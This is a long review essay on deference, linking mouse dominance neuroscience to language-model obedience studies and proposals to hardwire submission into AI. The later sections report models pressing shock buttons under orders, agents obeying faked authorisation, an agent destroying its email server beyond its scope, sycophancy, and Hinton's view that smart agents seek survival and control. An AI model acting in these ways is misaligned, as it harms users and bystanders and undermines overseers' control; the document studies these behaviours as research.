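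In the reward-competition test, mice compete for a sweet drink, whereas a mouse that yields in the tube test loses almost nothing. Each mouse first learns alone that a tone means the drink is about to arrive at a spout. Then two mice share the chamber, and only one can comfortably drink. De Paula Cunha Almeida and colleagues used vanilla-flavoured liquid, delivered 4 seconds after the tone began, and ran 19 trials in 31 minutes. Padilla-Coreano, Batra and colleagues (2022), who designed the test, found in *Cortical ensembles orchestrate social competition via hypothalamic outputs* that mice that won in the tube also got more of the drink and were better at shoving their cagemates aside. The tube test therefore seems to measure something that still matters when yielding means losing a reward.

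### How winning leaves a record

In *Bidirectional Control of Social Hierarchy by Synaptic Efficacy in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Wang and colleagues (2011) recorded stronger excitatory signals to cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, in high-ranking mice than in their subordinates. This difference might have been a result of winning, so the researchers changed the strength of the connections, using proteins listed in *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior*. Subordinates rose in rank when their prefrontal cells made extra Ras or GluR4, which strengthen the connections. Dominant mice fell in rank when their cells made Rap or a fragment of GluR4, which weaken them.

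Hu's group next looked at what these cells do during a contest. Some prefrontal cells fired faster while a mouse pushed or resisted a push, but not while it retreated, as Ferreira-Fernandes and Peça describe in *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* (2022). Zhou, Zhu and colleagues called this firing effort-related in *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance* (2017). They also used optogenetics, in which a virus gives chosen cells a light-sensitive protein so that a flash of light makes them fire. With the light on, mice beat cagemates that had outranked them.

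Some of the mice kept winning with the light off. Neuroscience News' *A Neural Switch for Becoming Alpha Male* reports that most mice with fewer than five light-assisted wins fell back to their old rank, while those with a longer run of wins all kept the new one. The record of past wins seems to be stored partly in the connections to the prefrontal cortex from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Mice rose in rank when the researchers strengthened those connections with rapid stimulation and fell when the researchers weakened them with slow stimulation. The abstract quoted in Bownds's *The brain circuits of a winner* (2017) adds that the same circuit carries dominance over from one kind of contest to another.

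After their brains recorded victories that the experimenters had arranged, these mice behaved like animals that had won unaided, although they had grown no stronger. A few wins, even arranged ones, may therefore be enough to stop an animal deferring. If an AI's deference drive kept a similar record, it would weaken each time the AI got its way, including when a supervisor simply let it.

Padilla-Coreano and colleagues studied one route from the prefrontal cortex, to the lateral hypothalamus, which helps regulate feeding and energy balance. When they used light to stimulate the cells on this route in nine mice, the animals won more rewards, spent longer at the spout and lost less time to being pushed off it. Light had no such effect in seven mice without the light-sensitive protein needed for stimulation. The stimulation didn't change how the mice sought the reward when alone, how much they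 ate in their home cage or how much general effort they made, so its effect seems to be specific to competition.

Recordings from the same region let a computer program predict whether a mouse would win or lose a trial about 30 seconds before it began. The program could also identify a mouse's rank when it was alone. Padilla-Coreano and colleagues concede that when two cagemates met, the recordings might have reflected the opponent's identity and the pair's history rather than rank. *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit* (2023) examined another route, from the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Subordinates used this route selectively when they started to push against a dominant mouse from an established hierarchy, which supports the idea that the relationship matters.

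### Learning whom to avoid

Osakada, Yan and colleagues (2024) report in *A dedicated hypothalamic oxytocin circuit controls aversive social learning* that a mouse that loses a single fight avoids the winner for weeks. They traced this learned avoidance to cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus that have receptors for oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding and care.

The Transmitter's *Newly found hypothalamus circuits shape bullying behaviors in mice* explains how the learning works. The pain of a bite makes a neighbouring group of cells release oxytocin just as the ventromedial cells are active. This combination seems to strengthen the connections that bring the ventromedial cells information about the attacker. After the fight, the ventromedial cells respond to that attacker, which they didn't do before, but not to a different mouse.

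Blocking the oxytocin receptors during the defeat prevented the avoidance, but blocking them afterwards did not, so mice need oxytocin to form the memory but not to keep it. When the researchers activated the ventromedial cells with light, mice learned to avoid others, aggressive or not. In a talk listed on World Wide as *Private oxytocin supply and its receptors in the hypothalamus for social avoidance*, Osakada reported that mice without the oxytocin-releasing cells learned avoidance poorly, and that stimulating those cells produced avoidance after a defeat normally too mild to cause it.

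This partly answers Byrnes's question of how an innate drive could pick out a supervisor. The mouse's genome specifies a pain signal and a set of cells ready to learn, and the mouse learns the rival's identity in its first bad fight. These cells are in the hypothalamus, which belongs to the part of the brain that Byrnes treats as mostly fixed, yet they change with experience.

The animal learns whom to avoid by being hurt, which is an unpleasant feature in a design. Staying away from the winner is also different from doing what the winner wants, and an AI that had learned to avoid its supervisors would be very hard to correct.

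Annegret Falkner's group at Princeton studied restraint in the attacker, which Lorenz had tried to explain in wolves. When an aggressive mouse prepares to fight a cagemate again, certain cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus become active, and inhibitory cells in the nearby preoptic area can silence them. Stimulating that inhibitory pathway put the mice into long, unmotivated states. Aggressive mice chose to spend time in the part of the cage where they received it. A second, local set of inhibitory cells can stop an attack that is under way.

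According to The Transmitter, both brakes on aggression become active when mouse pups are present. Activating one of them may be pleasant for the mouse. A helpless animal's presence coincides with a physical check on a stronger animal's aggression, which is better evidence than Lorenz had for the kind of inhibition he proposed. But pups are a special case in many mammals, and the report describes no test of whether a beaten adult's submissive posture has the same effect.

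### Cells that help a loser stay beaten

In 2025, Mao-Ting Hsu, Jeffery Wickens and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) looked for the source of the loser effect, which makes an animal more likely to yield after a defeat. OIST's *The loser’s brain* describes how they first used tube tests to rank the mice in each cage. They then matched dominant mice against dominant mice from other cages, and subordinates against subordinates, so that each contest made a dominant mouse lose or a subordinate mouse win. Afterwards they ranked the mice in each cage again.

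Dominant mice that had lost to a stranger dropped in rank among their cagemates, who had taken no part in the defeat, while subordinates that had beaten a stranger rose.

The researchers then destroyed the cholinergic interneurons in the dorsomedial striatum. These cells release the chemical messenger acetylcholine, and earlier work had linked them to an animal's ability to adapt its behaviour to new circumstances. OIST's press release states that mice without them no longer lost rank after a defeat, while the winner effect stayed the same. The paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Social Brain* reprints, reports only that the loser effect was smaller. Hsu's doctoral thesis, *Cholinergic Interneurons of the Dorsomedial Striatum Mediate Winner-Loser Effects on Social Hierarchy*, adds that mice from different cages still formed a new order between themselves after the operation, which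 means they could still lose.

OIST concludes that winning and losing depend on different circuits, with winning closer to learning from reward and losing closer to a decision about a new situation. However, the loser effect was measured in mice that had started at the top and the winner effect in mice that had started at the bottom, so the operation's effect may have depended on a mouse's starting rank rather than on whether it lost or won. Other work suggests that winning has its own mechanism. The Transmitter reports that when a mouse defeats opponents day after day, the connections in its aggression circuits become more stable and the mouse becomes more aggressive.

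Defeat probably affects other brain regions besides the striatum. *Historical loss weakens competitive behavior by remodeling ventral hippocampal dynamics* (2025) implicates the hippocampus, which is important for memory. *Prefrontal cortical control of a brainstem social behavior circuit* had already found that defeat weakens the connection between the prefrontal cortex and a brainstem area involved in defensive responses. When researchers inhibited that connection, mice behaved as if they had been defeated.

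In zebrafish too, a pathway from the habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, helps determine whether a fighter continues or surrenders. *The habenula-interpeduncular nucleus-median raphe pathway regulates the outcome of social dominance conflicts* (Matsumata, Hirao and colleagues, 2025) describes how acetylcholine from the habenula of a losing fish activates silent connections further along the pathway, and reports that the corresponding pathway in mice also affects who wins. The fish and mouse lineages separated more than 400 million years ago, so at least some of the machinery for giving up is probably very old, which favours the view that yielding has an innate basis.

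### A thalamic hub for rank

Most tube-test studies used males that had lived together. Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, started with males that lived alone and had never met, to watch the hierarchy form. For about a week the mice took turns as intruders in each other's cages, and for another week they met in the tube.

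Tube-test results were erratic when the mice had never met, and became consistent only after the visits. Defensive behaviour, such as avoiding the other mouse, predicted a mouse's later rank, but body weight and readiness to attack during the visits did not. Low-ranking mice were more defensive, and how defensive a mouse was depended on which mouse it faced. Harvard MCB's *Neural Circuit and Molecular Mechanism Underlying Social Hierarchy Identified* describes mid-ranking mice as submissive towards those above them and assertive towards those below. The hierarchy seems to have formed mainly because some mice gave way, not because others forced them to.

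The mediodorsal thalamus, where Zhou and colleagues had found the record of winning, was more active in top-ranking mice than in bottom-ranking ones after a tournament. Nelson and colleagues destroyed this region in some groups before the mice met, and the ranks in those groups kept shifting. When the researchers destroyed it after the ranks had settled, the ranks stayed the same. The two studies used mice with different histories, but if ranks can survive without this region, its connections can't be the only record of who beat whom.

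In top-ranking mice, more of the thalamic cells were of an excitable type that can fire very rapidly. This appears to be partly due to TRPM3, an ion channel that lets calcium through the cell's outer membrane and makes the cell fire more readily. Some thalamic cells in top-ranking mice contained more of the messenger RNA for TRPM3. The thalamic cells also received stronger excitatory signals from the orbitofrontal cortex in top-ranking mice, and stronger inhibitory signals from the basal forebrain in lower-ranking mice.

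The thalamus in turn excites inhibitory cells in the rear part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and these quieten the region's main output cells. Nelson and colleagues intervened at each point in this circuit, and the table shows how this affected the competitive performance of mice in settled groups. A dash means the comparison did not include mice of that rank.

| Intervention | Top mouse | Second mouse | Bottom mouse |
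|---|---|---|---|
| Excite the thalamic hub | No change | – | Rose |
| Activate TRPM3 in the hub | No change | No change | Rose |
| Block TRPM3 in the hub | No change | Fell | No change |
| Excite the input from the orbitofrontal cortex | No change | No change | Rose |
| Excite the inhibitory input from the basal forebrain | No change | Fell | No change |
| Excite the inhibitory cells in the cingulate | No change | – | Rose |
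| Silence the inhibitory cells in the cingulate | Fell | – | No change |

The top mouse can't rise and the bottom mouse can't fall, so several of the "no change" entries mean little. Blocking TRPM3 could have made the top mouse fall but didn't. Only silencing the cingulate cells made it fall. Directly inhibiting the thalamic hub affected neither the top nor the bottom mouse. The successful interventions changed performance only temporarily, whereas the longer runs of light-assisted wins in the 2017 study had more lasting effects.

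Second-ranked mice are the most informative because they both win and lose, and their brain activity differed depending on which mouse they met. When such a mouse beat the one below it, 49% of the recorded cells in its cingulate cortex became less active and 29% became more active. When it lost to the mouse above it, 27% became less active and 42% became more active. Prefrontal and cingulate activity began to change several seconds before contact in winners, but at about the moment of contact in losers. Winners apparently recognised the opponent, or at least the situation, from a distance.

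Smell is one of the cues. When Nelson and colleagues dabbed urine from a top-ranking mouse onto a bottom-ranking one, the bottom mouse did better in 66% of trials. Like the lead weight on the spider's back, the urine gave the animal a sign of high rank that it did not actually have. Perhaps its opponents mistook it for a higher-ranking mouse, or perhaps the scent made it bolder. The urine did not have this effect in groups whose thalamus the researchers had destroyed.

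Nelson and colleagues did not measure the TRPM3 channel before the mice met, so it remains unclear whether top-ranking mice have more of it because they won or whether having more helped them win.

### Yielding or just not trying

Several of these experiments raise rank by making a mouse try harder, which isn't quite the same as switching off a drive to yield. The prefrontal cells that Zhou and colleagues studied were active when a mouse pushed or resisted, so when these cells are quiet, a mouse may back out simply because it has stopped trying. In the latest study of this kind, *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata to the dorsal raphe*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) likewise report that a group of midbrain cells becomes more active when a male mouse begins an effortful action in the tube.

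Nelson and colleagues suggest that high prefrontal activity encourages approach while low cingulate activity dulls the sense of threat. On that view, a subordinate backs out because it is less motivated to approach, more frightened or both. The evidence for circuits dedicated to yielding comes more from the cells that keep a defeated mouse subordinate and from the oxytocin circuit, where a defeat produces a lasting and fairly specific change.

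Researchers can turn yielding up or down without changing an animal's strength, which suggests that deference doesn't have to follow actual fighting ability. This is mildly encouraging for a designer who wants an AI to keep deferring after it becomes more capable than its supervisors. But the same experiments show that deference is easily lost, because a mouse keeps revising which animals it yields to, and a short run of victories or a small dose of a drug can reverse the result. Unlike the mouse's reflexive dash from a dark shape overhead, yielding depends on remembering past contests and recognising the opponent, and an error in either can make a mouse defer to the wrong animal.

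Yielding may also affect an animal's mood. *Functional specialization of mPFC-BLA and mPFC-NAc pathways in affective state representation* (2026) compared littermates that won repeated tube tests with littermates that lost them. The two groups had behaved alike beforehand, but afterwards the losers avoided the open centre of an arena, a standard sign of anxiety in mice, and almost lost their usual preference for company. This resembles the withdrawal that Price and Gilbert thought lay behind some human depression, although the contests caused no injuries. It is unknown whether a designer could copy the yielding without also copying the distress.

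### From male mice to people

Nearly all these animals were male laboratory mice, and Nelson and colleagues note that female mice establish rank by different strategies. Tube contests are brief, and experimenters often match the opponents for weight, so the contests can't show whether a much stronger mouse would keep yielding to a weak one. None of these studies tested whether a mouse would carry out another's wishes, so they concern submission rather than obedience.

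The results also depend on how a laboratory measures rank. De Paula Cunha Almeida and colleagues ranked their mice by rewards won, by urine marks and by aggressive encounters, and found that each ranking was associated with a different pattern of brain activity. Rank affected brain activity most when a mouse received its reward alone, which is odd if these circuits exist mainly to settle contests. Technology Networks' *Brain signals teach mice to avoid bullies* reports that the researchers studying the oxytocin circuit had not yet tested it in more natural hierarchies and expect other brain systems to be involved.

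Research on people has implicated some of the same brain regions, but mostly without testing causes. Ferreira-Fernandes and Peça describe a brain-imaging experiment in which volunteers played a computer game against opponents of supposedly higher or lower rank. Higher-ranked opponents produced more activity in several areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex. When ranks could change during the game, the amygdala, the thalamus and the medial prefrontal cortex also responded more strongly. These three areas were not significantly active when the volunteers believed they were playing against computers.

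## Obedience tests on language models, 2022 to 2026

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train them to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Several research groups have adapted Milgram's experiment to find out what a model does when an instruction is harmful.

In an early study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) had a model continue a written record of Milgram's experiment. The record might describe a Ms. Wagner at the shock generator, and the model filled in what she did after each wrong answer. Of 100 such characters, 75 went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 people in Milgram's first experiment. The model, text-davinci-002, came before modern safety training. It was predicting what a person would do, not being ordered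 to hurt anyone itself, and its prediction was fairly close.

### Eleven models and twelve buttons

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) cast 11 openly available models as the teacher, who takes the experimenter's orders. Fixed scripts supplied the lines of the experimenter and the learner. The teacher had 12 shock buttons instead of Milgram's 30 switches. When the learner made a mistake, the model had to begin its reply with one word for pressing the button or another for refusing, and could then add a comment. The experimenter answered each of the first five refusals in a run with a prod, and a sixth refusal ended the run.

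Three things varied between runs. In half the runs, the program deleted the model's comments from the conversation, as developers sometimes do to save space, so the model could see only whether it had pressed or refused. In half, the fifth prod was a threat: "I will need to shut you down unless you comply." In half, the program made every odd-numbered press itself and recorded it as the model's. Each model did 30 runs in each of the eight combinations, for a total of 2,640 runs across all models. The table shows the number of runs in which the model pressed the last button.

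| Model | Comments kept (of 120) | Comments deleted (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 113 | 117 |
| Gemma 3n | 83 | 119 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral Small | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Pihlakas and Dagohoy emphasise that most models reached or approached the last button. Ten of the eleven pressed it at least once, but only 800 runs (30%) got that far, and three models accounted for 615 of them. In the version closest to Milgram's, with comments kept, no threat and no scripted presses, the figure was 65 of 330 (20%). An average over models is not very informative, since it depends on which ones the researchers chose. The three most obedient models are small, but size does not predict obedience well in these tests. Llama 3.1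 8B seldom reached the end, while DeepSeek-V3, more than eighty times as large, did so in nearly a third of its runs.

The threat of shutdown made almost no difference. Models reached the last button in 406 runs with the threat in the script and 394 without it. But a model received the threat only after its fifth refusal, so most of the obedient runs probably ended before it came up, and fear of being switched off can't explain the obedience in those runs.

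### Protest and refusal

Many models wrote that they were distressed but pressed the button anyway, much as Milgram's participants sweated and continued. Pihlakas and Dagohoy found these protests in the logs but have not counted them. The nearest thing to a measurement is the number of buttons between a model's first refusal and the point where it finally stopped. In the version closest to Milgram's, LFM2 first refused at about the ninth button on average, yet it continued to the last one in 28 of 30 runs. In at least one run, gpt-oss-20B refused the first button but later pressed the twelfth. Kimi-K2.5, by contrast, always quit within four buttons of its first refusal.

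Trembling was fairly good evidence that a person in Milgram's laboratory was in conflict, but a model's written distress is weaker evidence because the model learned from human writing, in which people in such scenes usually express distress. Whether or not the models were in conflict, anyone who judged them by their comments would have expected far more of them to stop.

Between 33% and 62% of gpt-oss-120b's replies broke the required format, depending on the version. The program discarded these replies and asked again, and the next reply was sometimes a press. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of the discarded replies were refusals, though they haven't checked. If they are right, the program could have recorded the model as obedient after it refused in the wrong format.

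### Continuing a pattern

Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect a simpler cause than obedience. A language model produces text by continuing the text so far, so after eight presses the most likely continuation may be a ninth, whatever the button now does to the learner. They compare this tendency to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to keep their beliefs in line with what they have already done, but place it at a lower level, in the repetition of words.

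Two results fit this idea. Deleting the comments, which left little but a list of presses, raised the number of runs that reached the end from 330 to 470. Scripted presses raised it from 341 to 459. The models were then responding to a history someone else had arranged, like the mice that kept winning after researchers had rigged their first few contests.

Both results have other explanations. The deleted comments contained the model's reasons for hesitating, and losing those could weaken its resistance even if the pattern had no effect. With scripted presses, the model made only six of the twelve decisions, so it had fewer chances to refuse. More runs would therefore have reached the end even if the earlier presses had no influence. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose a better test, which is to hide the model's past actions from it and see whether obedience falls.

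The hypothesis matters for corrigibility because a system that continues out of momentum might also be slow to stop. The experiment didn't test this, because its experimenter only ever ordered the models to continue.

### Condemning the act afterwards

Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, described a similar experiment in the CTech interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team gave Milgram's scenario to AI agents (models set up to take actions as well as answer questions), including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. Of 80 runs, 79% continued to 450 volts. The researchers then asked the agents to rate the morality of what they had done, and they consistently rated 450 volts as worse than 300, and 300 as worse than 15.

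Ben-Zion concludes that the agents understood that the act was wrong and still obeyed. The ratings show that the agents could rank the shocks when asked, but not that they made any such judgement while choosing. The task may not have prompted one. A designer would need to know whether the agents judged the act wrong and obeyed anyway or never judged it at all, because the two cases need different remedies.

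The set-up also seems to matter a great deal. If Ben-Zion's team divided its runs equally among those four models, Kimi must have gone to the end in at least three of its twenty runs. In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's tests, Kimi-K2.5 never did so in 240 runs. The two teams may have used different versions of Kimi, but Ben-Zion's team also told any agent that gave being an AI as its reason for refusing to imagine that it was human, which removes one reason for refusing.

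### Rank and responsibility

Two other studies did not use the shock generator. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* reports on 20 models and about 10.1 million medical decisions, each with an unsafe option. Some prompts were neutral, while others added one of six pressures, such as urgency, a threat, an appeal to authority or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. The models chose or endorsed the unsafe option in 11.7% of cases. Some of those answers may have been ordinary medical mistakes, but neutral prompts produced the fewest unsafe answers, and appeals to authority and the transfer of responsibility produced the most.

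Milgram's participant Fred Prozi may have been relieved when the experimenter accepted responsibility. A model has no career or legal liability, so its response to the same assurance looks more like imitation of human behavior than relief.

A short reminder to check the order, or to refer it to someone else if it seemed unsafe, reduced harmful answers. The rate fell from 10.6% to 7.2% in invented cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% in cases based on real hospital discharges.

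Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, isolated the effect of rank. They assigned pairs of models roles such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and had one ask the other for something that models are supposed to refuse. Some requests were as mild as a dirty joke. In all six models, the request succeeded more often when it came from the superior:

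| Model | Request from subordinate | Request from superior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

The gap of 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points is small compared with Milgram's effects, and more than 88% of the superiors' requests failed. Another model decided which replies counted as compliance, and human raters agreed with it only about 80% of the time. Such errors would be more likely to obscure the gap than create it, unless rank affected the judging model's decisions.

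Rank also had less influence on some larger models. In the Mistral family, the gap was 3.3 points in a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and disappeared in one with 24 billion. Instructing GPT-5 not to show this bias brought its compliance close to zero for both ranks. Compliance fell slightly over the course of a conversation in the models that Vijjini and colleagues tested this way. This is some evidence that compliance doesn't generally gain momentum, though these conversations didn't escalate step by step as Milgram's experiments did.

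In these tests, authority consists of a few words in a prompt, which anyone can type. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents' compliance with a rule collapsed when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption. Such a claim is at least as crude a sign of authority as the experimenter's grey coat in Milgram's studies, and it is easier to fake. Agents in 2026 also exceeded their authorised scope. In a trial described by Bau Lab (2026), an agent running on Kimi-K2.5 destroyed its email server to protect a secret. Compliance with harmful orders and disregard of limits can therefore coexist.

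### Sycophancy and appeasement

A model can also defer without receiving an order, as in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) treats sycophancy as a kind of obedience and compares prompts in which a user "thinks" something with prompts in which the user "believes" it.

Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving somebody. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

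That last result helps explain where sycophancy comes from. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, and if people rate flattery highly, training will produce more of it. Natural selection may have favoured appeasement in animals in a loosely similar way.

Animals appease rivals that might attack, whereas language models flatter users even when they are calm. In this respect the models are closer to a young hunter who praises a skilled one to stay in his company. An animal can also appease a rival without conceding anything, while a sycophantic model gives up the accuracy of its answer. Sycophancy may be the more troublesome kind of deference for a supervisor, because a model that praises a bad plan for moving a customer database looks cooperative until the data is lost.

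Users can also influence agents without having any rank. In another study that Ben-Zion described to CTech, agents were more likely to carry out a risky request, such as ordering 20 packs of sleeping pills, if the user had earlier expressed severe distress.

### Three objections

Aher and colleagues thought it almost certain that their models' training text included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so they wrote a new scenario to get round this. Familiarity with the experiment could raise or lower the measured obedience rate, because a model might reproduce the famous result or might refuse if its training text also included the lesson usually drawn from it. The studies of medical decisions and job roles are less exposed to this problem. They also found deference to authority, which amounted to a few percentage points in the job roles.

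A second objection is that the models may have treated the scene as fiction. No learner existed, and an agent that has just been told to imagine being human has good reason to think it is playing a part. Researchers still argue about how many of Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real, and asking a model what it believed doesn't settle the question. The objection is strongest for the shock experiments and weaker where the text itself is the harmful output, since an unsafe discharge instruction reads the same whether or not the patient is real. An agent that can't reliably tell a test from a real task might also treat the real task as fiction.

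The third objection concerns what these results could be a precedent for, since nobody wrote an innate drive to defer into these models. Researchers largely agree that the models acquired their deference from human text and later training, but they know less about how much each contributes. Vijjini told Science News that models simply copy the dynamics of real conversations. His team also found that preference tuning, a late stage of training based on which answers people prefer, hardly changed the gap between ranks, and inferred that the gap comes mainly from the original text. That inference goes a little too far, because all the models they compared had already had some instruction training.

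If the copying explanation is right, a model's obedience is largely copied from human obedience, and citing it beside Milgram's results as a separate precedent for a deference drive would count much of the same evidence twice.

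## Proposals to build deference into AI, 2022 to 2026

Some researchers want to give future AI systems an innate drive to defer. Others prefer a different motive that might serve the same purpose, such as parental care or a love of truth.

### LeCun's drive to submit

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, published a design for an autonomous AI in 2022. A module called the intrinsic cost, which he compared to pain and pleasure, would score each situation, and learning could not alter this module. A second module, the critic, would learn to predict the first module's future scores.

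LeCun later argued on Twitter that designers could hardwire submission as well. Harrison Dupré quotes his argument in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. LeCun said that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and that most leaders have no problem with this. He said evolution gave humans drives to dominate and to submit, and concluded that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

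Some readers objected that people had used similar claims to justify slavery and colonialism. LeCun replied that he didn't believe in any natural hierarchical structure, and Harrison Dupré thinks he contradicted himself. But the two claims are compatible, because a tendency to yield can be innate even if each animal has to learn whom to yield to, as hens do.

LeCun's comparison with clever staff is less reassuring than he suggests. An adviser who can outwit a minister still depends on a salary, and would face the minister's other staff, the courts and the police if they defied the minister. Generals, who command soldiers, sometimes overthrow governments. Most animals also submit only while the rival is stronger or has allies. LeCun's argument gives no reason to expect a drive to submit to keep working once a designer has removed those conditions.

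### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, thinks efforts to make AI submissive will fail. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that companies were trying to keep people dominant over AI systems that would become much smarter than people. The TechSpot article *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes his prediction that such systems will have "all sorts of ways to get around that".

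Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports the rest of Hinton's argument. Hinton says any smart AI agent will soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so people can't count on staying in charge by force. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, so he wants developers to give AI maternal instincts. He expects most such AIs to keep these instincts even if they could remove them, because they wouldn't want people to die.

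The last step relies on agents' tendency to protect their current goals. But an agent with a slightly wrong idea of care would also protect that idea and resist people who tried to correct it. As the earlier cases of parental care showed, parents also withdraw care in some circumstances and overrule the children they love.

LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own approach, which he calls objective-driven AI, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Such a system could act only to complete objectives that people gave it, subject to hardwired guardrails. These would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun added that parental instincts sometimes include deference to offspring,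 and that a side effect of these instincts is that people and many other animals also protect helpless creatures of other species.

Hinton and LeCun both want to hardwire motives, but they disagree about subservience. Hinton's objection is strongest against external controls, such as a locked server, because an AI with a subgoal of gaining control would have a reason to defeat them. An AI that wanted to submit would have less reason to look for a way around that drive. It might still find one by accident, since a list of rules covers only the situations its designers foresaw. LeCun's two main guardrails, subservience and empathy, can also conflict. If a sick man orders a robot to throw away his medicine, obeying him could harm him, so a designer would have to decide which guardrail takes priority.

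The Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that a machine could have maternal instincts. According to a summary by TechCentral.ie, he argues that these instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and that would not guarantee how it would behave once its incentives changed.

The appeal to chemistry is not decisive. Oxytocin matters in a mother's brain because of its effects, such as changing which signals prompt her to act, and a program might produce those effects by other means. Whether the program would feel anything is a separate question from whether it would protect a child. The worry about incentives is harder to answer, and it applies equally to a simulated drive to submit.

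### Alignment as good as a trained dog's

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that people should demand no better behaviour from a general AI than from well-behaved humans and trained animals. His standard is that the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

He reaches this conclusion by comparing a submissive agent, which would be obedient, honest, reliable and transparent, with a capable one, which would need autonomy, creativity, its own motives and lifelong learning. Even an agent that waits tables would need these, because nobody can specify in advance everything that may happen in a restaurant. The attributes that let an agent improvise also let it deceive and disobey, so he thinks designers must trade some obedience for usefulness.

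Minai wants to give AI innate traits that make it easier to align, possibly including some permanent ones. He would make its drives and ways of processing information more like those of animals, so that people and AI could understand each other better. He would also teach it values in stages from the beginning, as people house-train a puppy before it has learned to do much else. Developers now mostly train a powerful model first and correct its behaviour afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

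*Endogenous alignment* argues that parents teach a one-year-old to say "please" and not to hit mostly through rewards and punishments, but that this works only because the child already has instincts that make it teachable. If so, training an AI the way people train children could fail unless the AI started with comparable instincts.

Minai warns that an AI that keeps learning could dilute its "factory settings" for good behaviour or deliberately erase them. The innate traits he proposes would face the same risk unless they really are unchangeable. His standard may also be too low for machines that work on a large scale. If a million copies of an AI each made 1,000 decisions a day and 99.99% were acceptable, people would face 100,000 unacceptable decisions every day.

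### Why status is too abstract for a drive

Byrnes wants to adapt human social drives for brain-like AGI, so he first has to work out which drives are innate. He thinks people can't literally have an innate desire for status, as many writers assume, because status, like "supervisor", is a learned concept that innate circuits can't recognise directly.

Suppose a teenager hears from Jun that Xiu thinks he is cute. He feels a rush of pleasure, so some innate circuit must have responded. But his knowledge of Jun, Xiu and what "cute" implies is a pattern of activity among learned connections, which differ between brains, so the genome can't contain a rule that refers to it. Byrnes compares a similar problem to editing an image classifier's training code so that the trained classifier is confused about the tyres of one model of car, even though the code only specifies how the classifier learns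 and has no line about tyres.

He concludes that the innate trigger must be something cruder, and that the desire for status grows out of it. The same trigger would also produce a desire for credit, a fear of blame and a wish to follow norms. He doesn't regard any of these as a means to status. People sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it, which suggests they aren't seeking status.

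The drive to submit that LeCun proposes has the same problem, so a programmer who accepts this argument has to find a simple trigger that leads a learning system towards deference.

### Approval reward

Byrnes suggests that the human trigger is a circuit that responds to other people's feelings. It produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whom that person is thinking about.

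| | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's feelings in general | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good |
| The other person's feelings about oneself | Approval Reward: being liked feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes how approval reward starts. The reward is strongest when two people pay attention to each other. If Zoe is looking at Bob and seems pleased, Bob's brain gives him a reward, and if she seems displeased, he gets the opposite. He comes to want Zoe to like him and what he does. The reward should be larger if the thought of Zoe excites him more, which would help explain why a hero's praise matters more than a stranger's.

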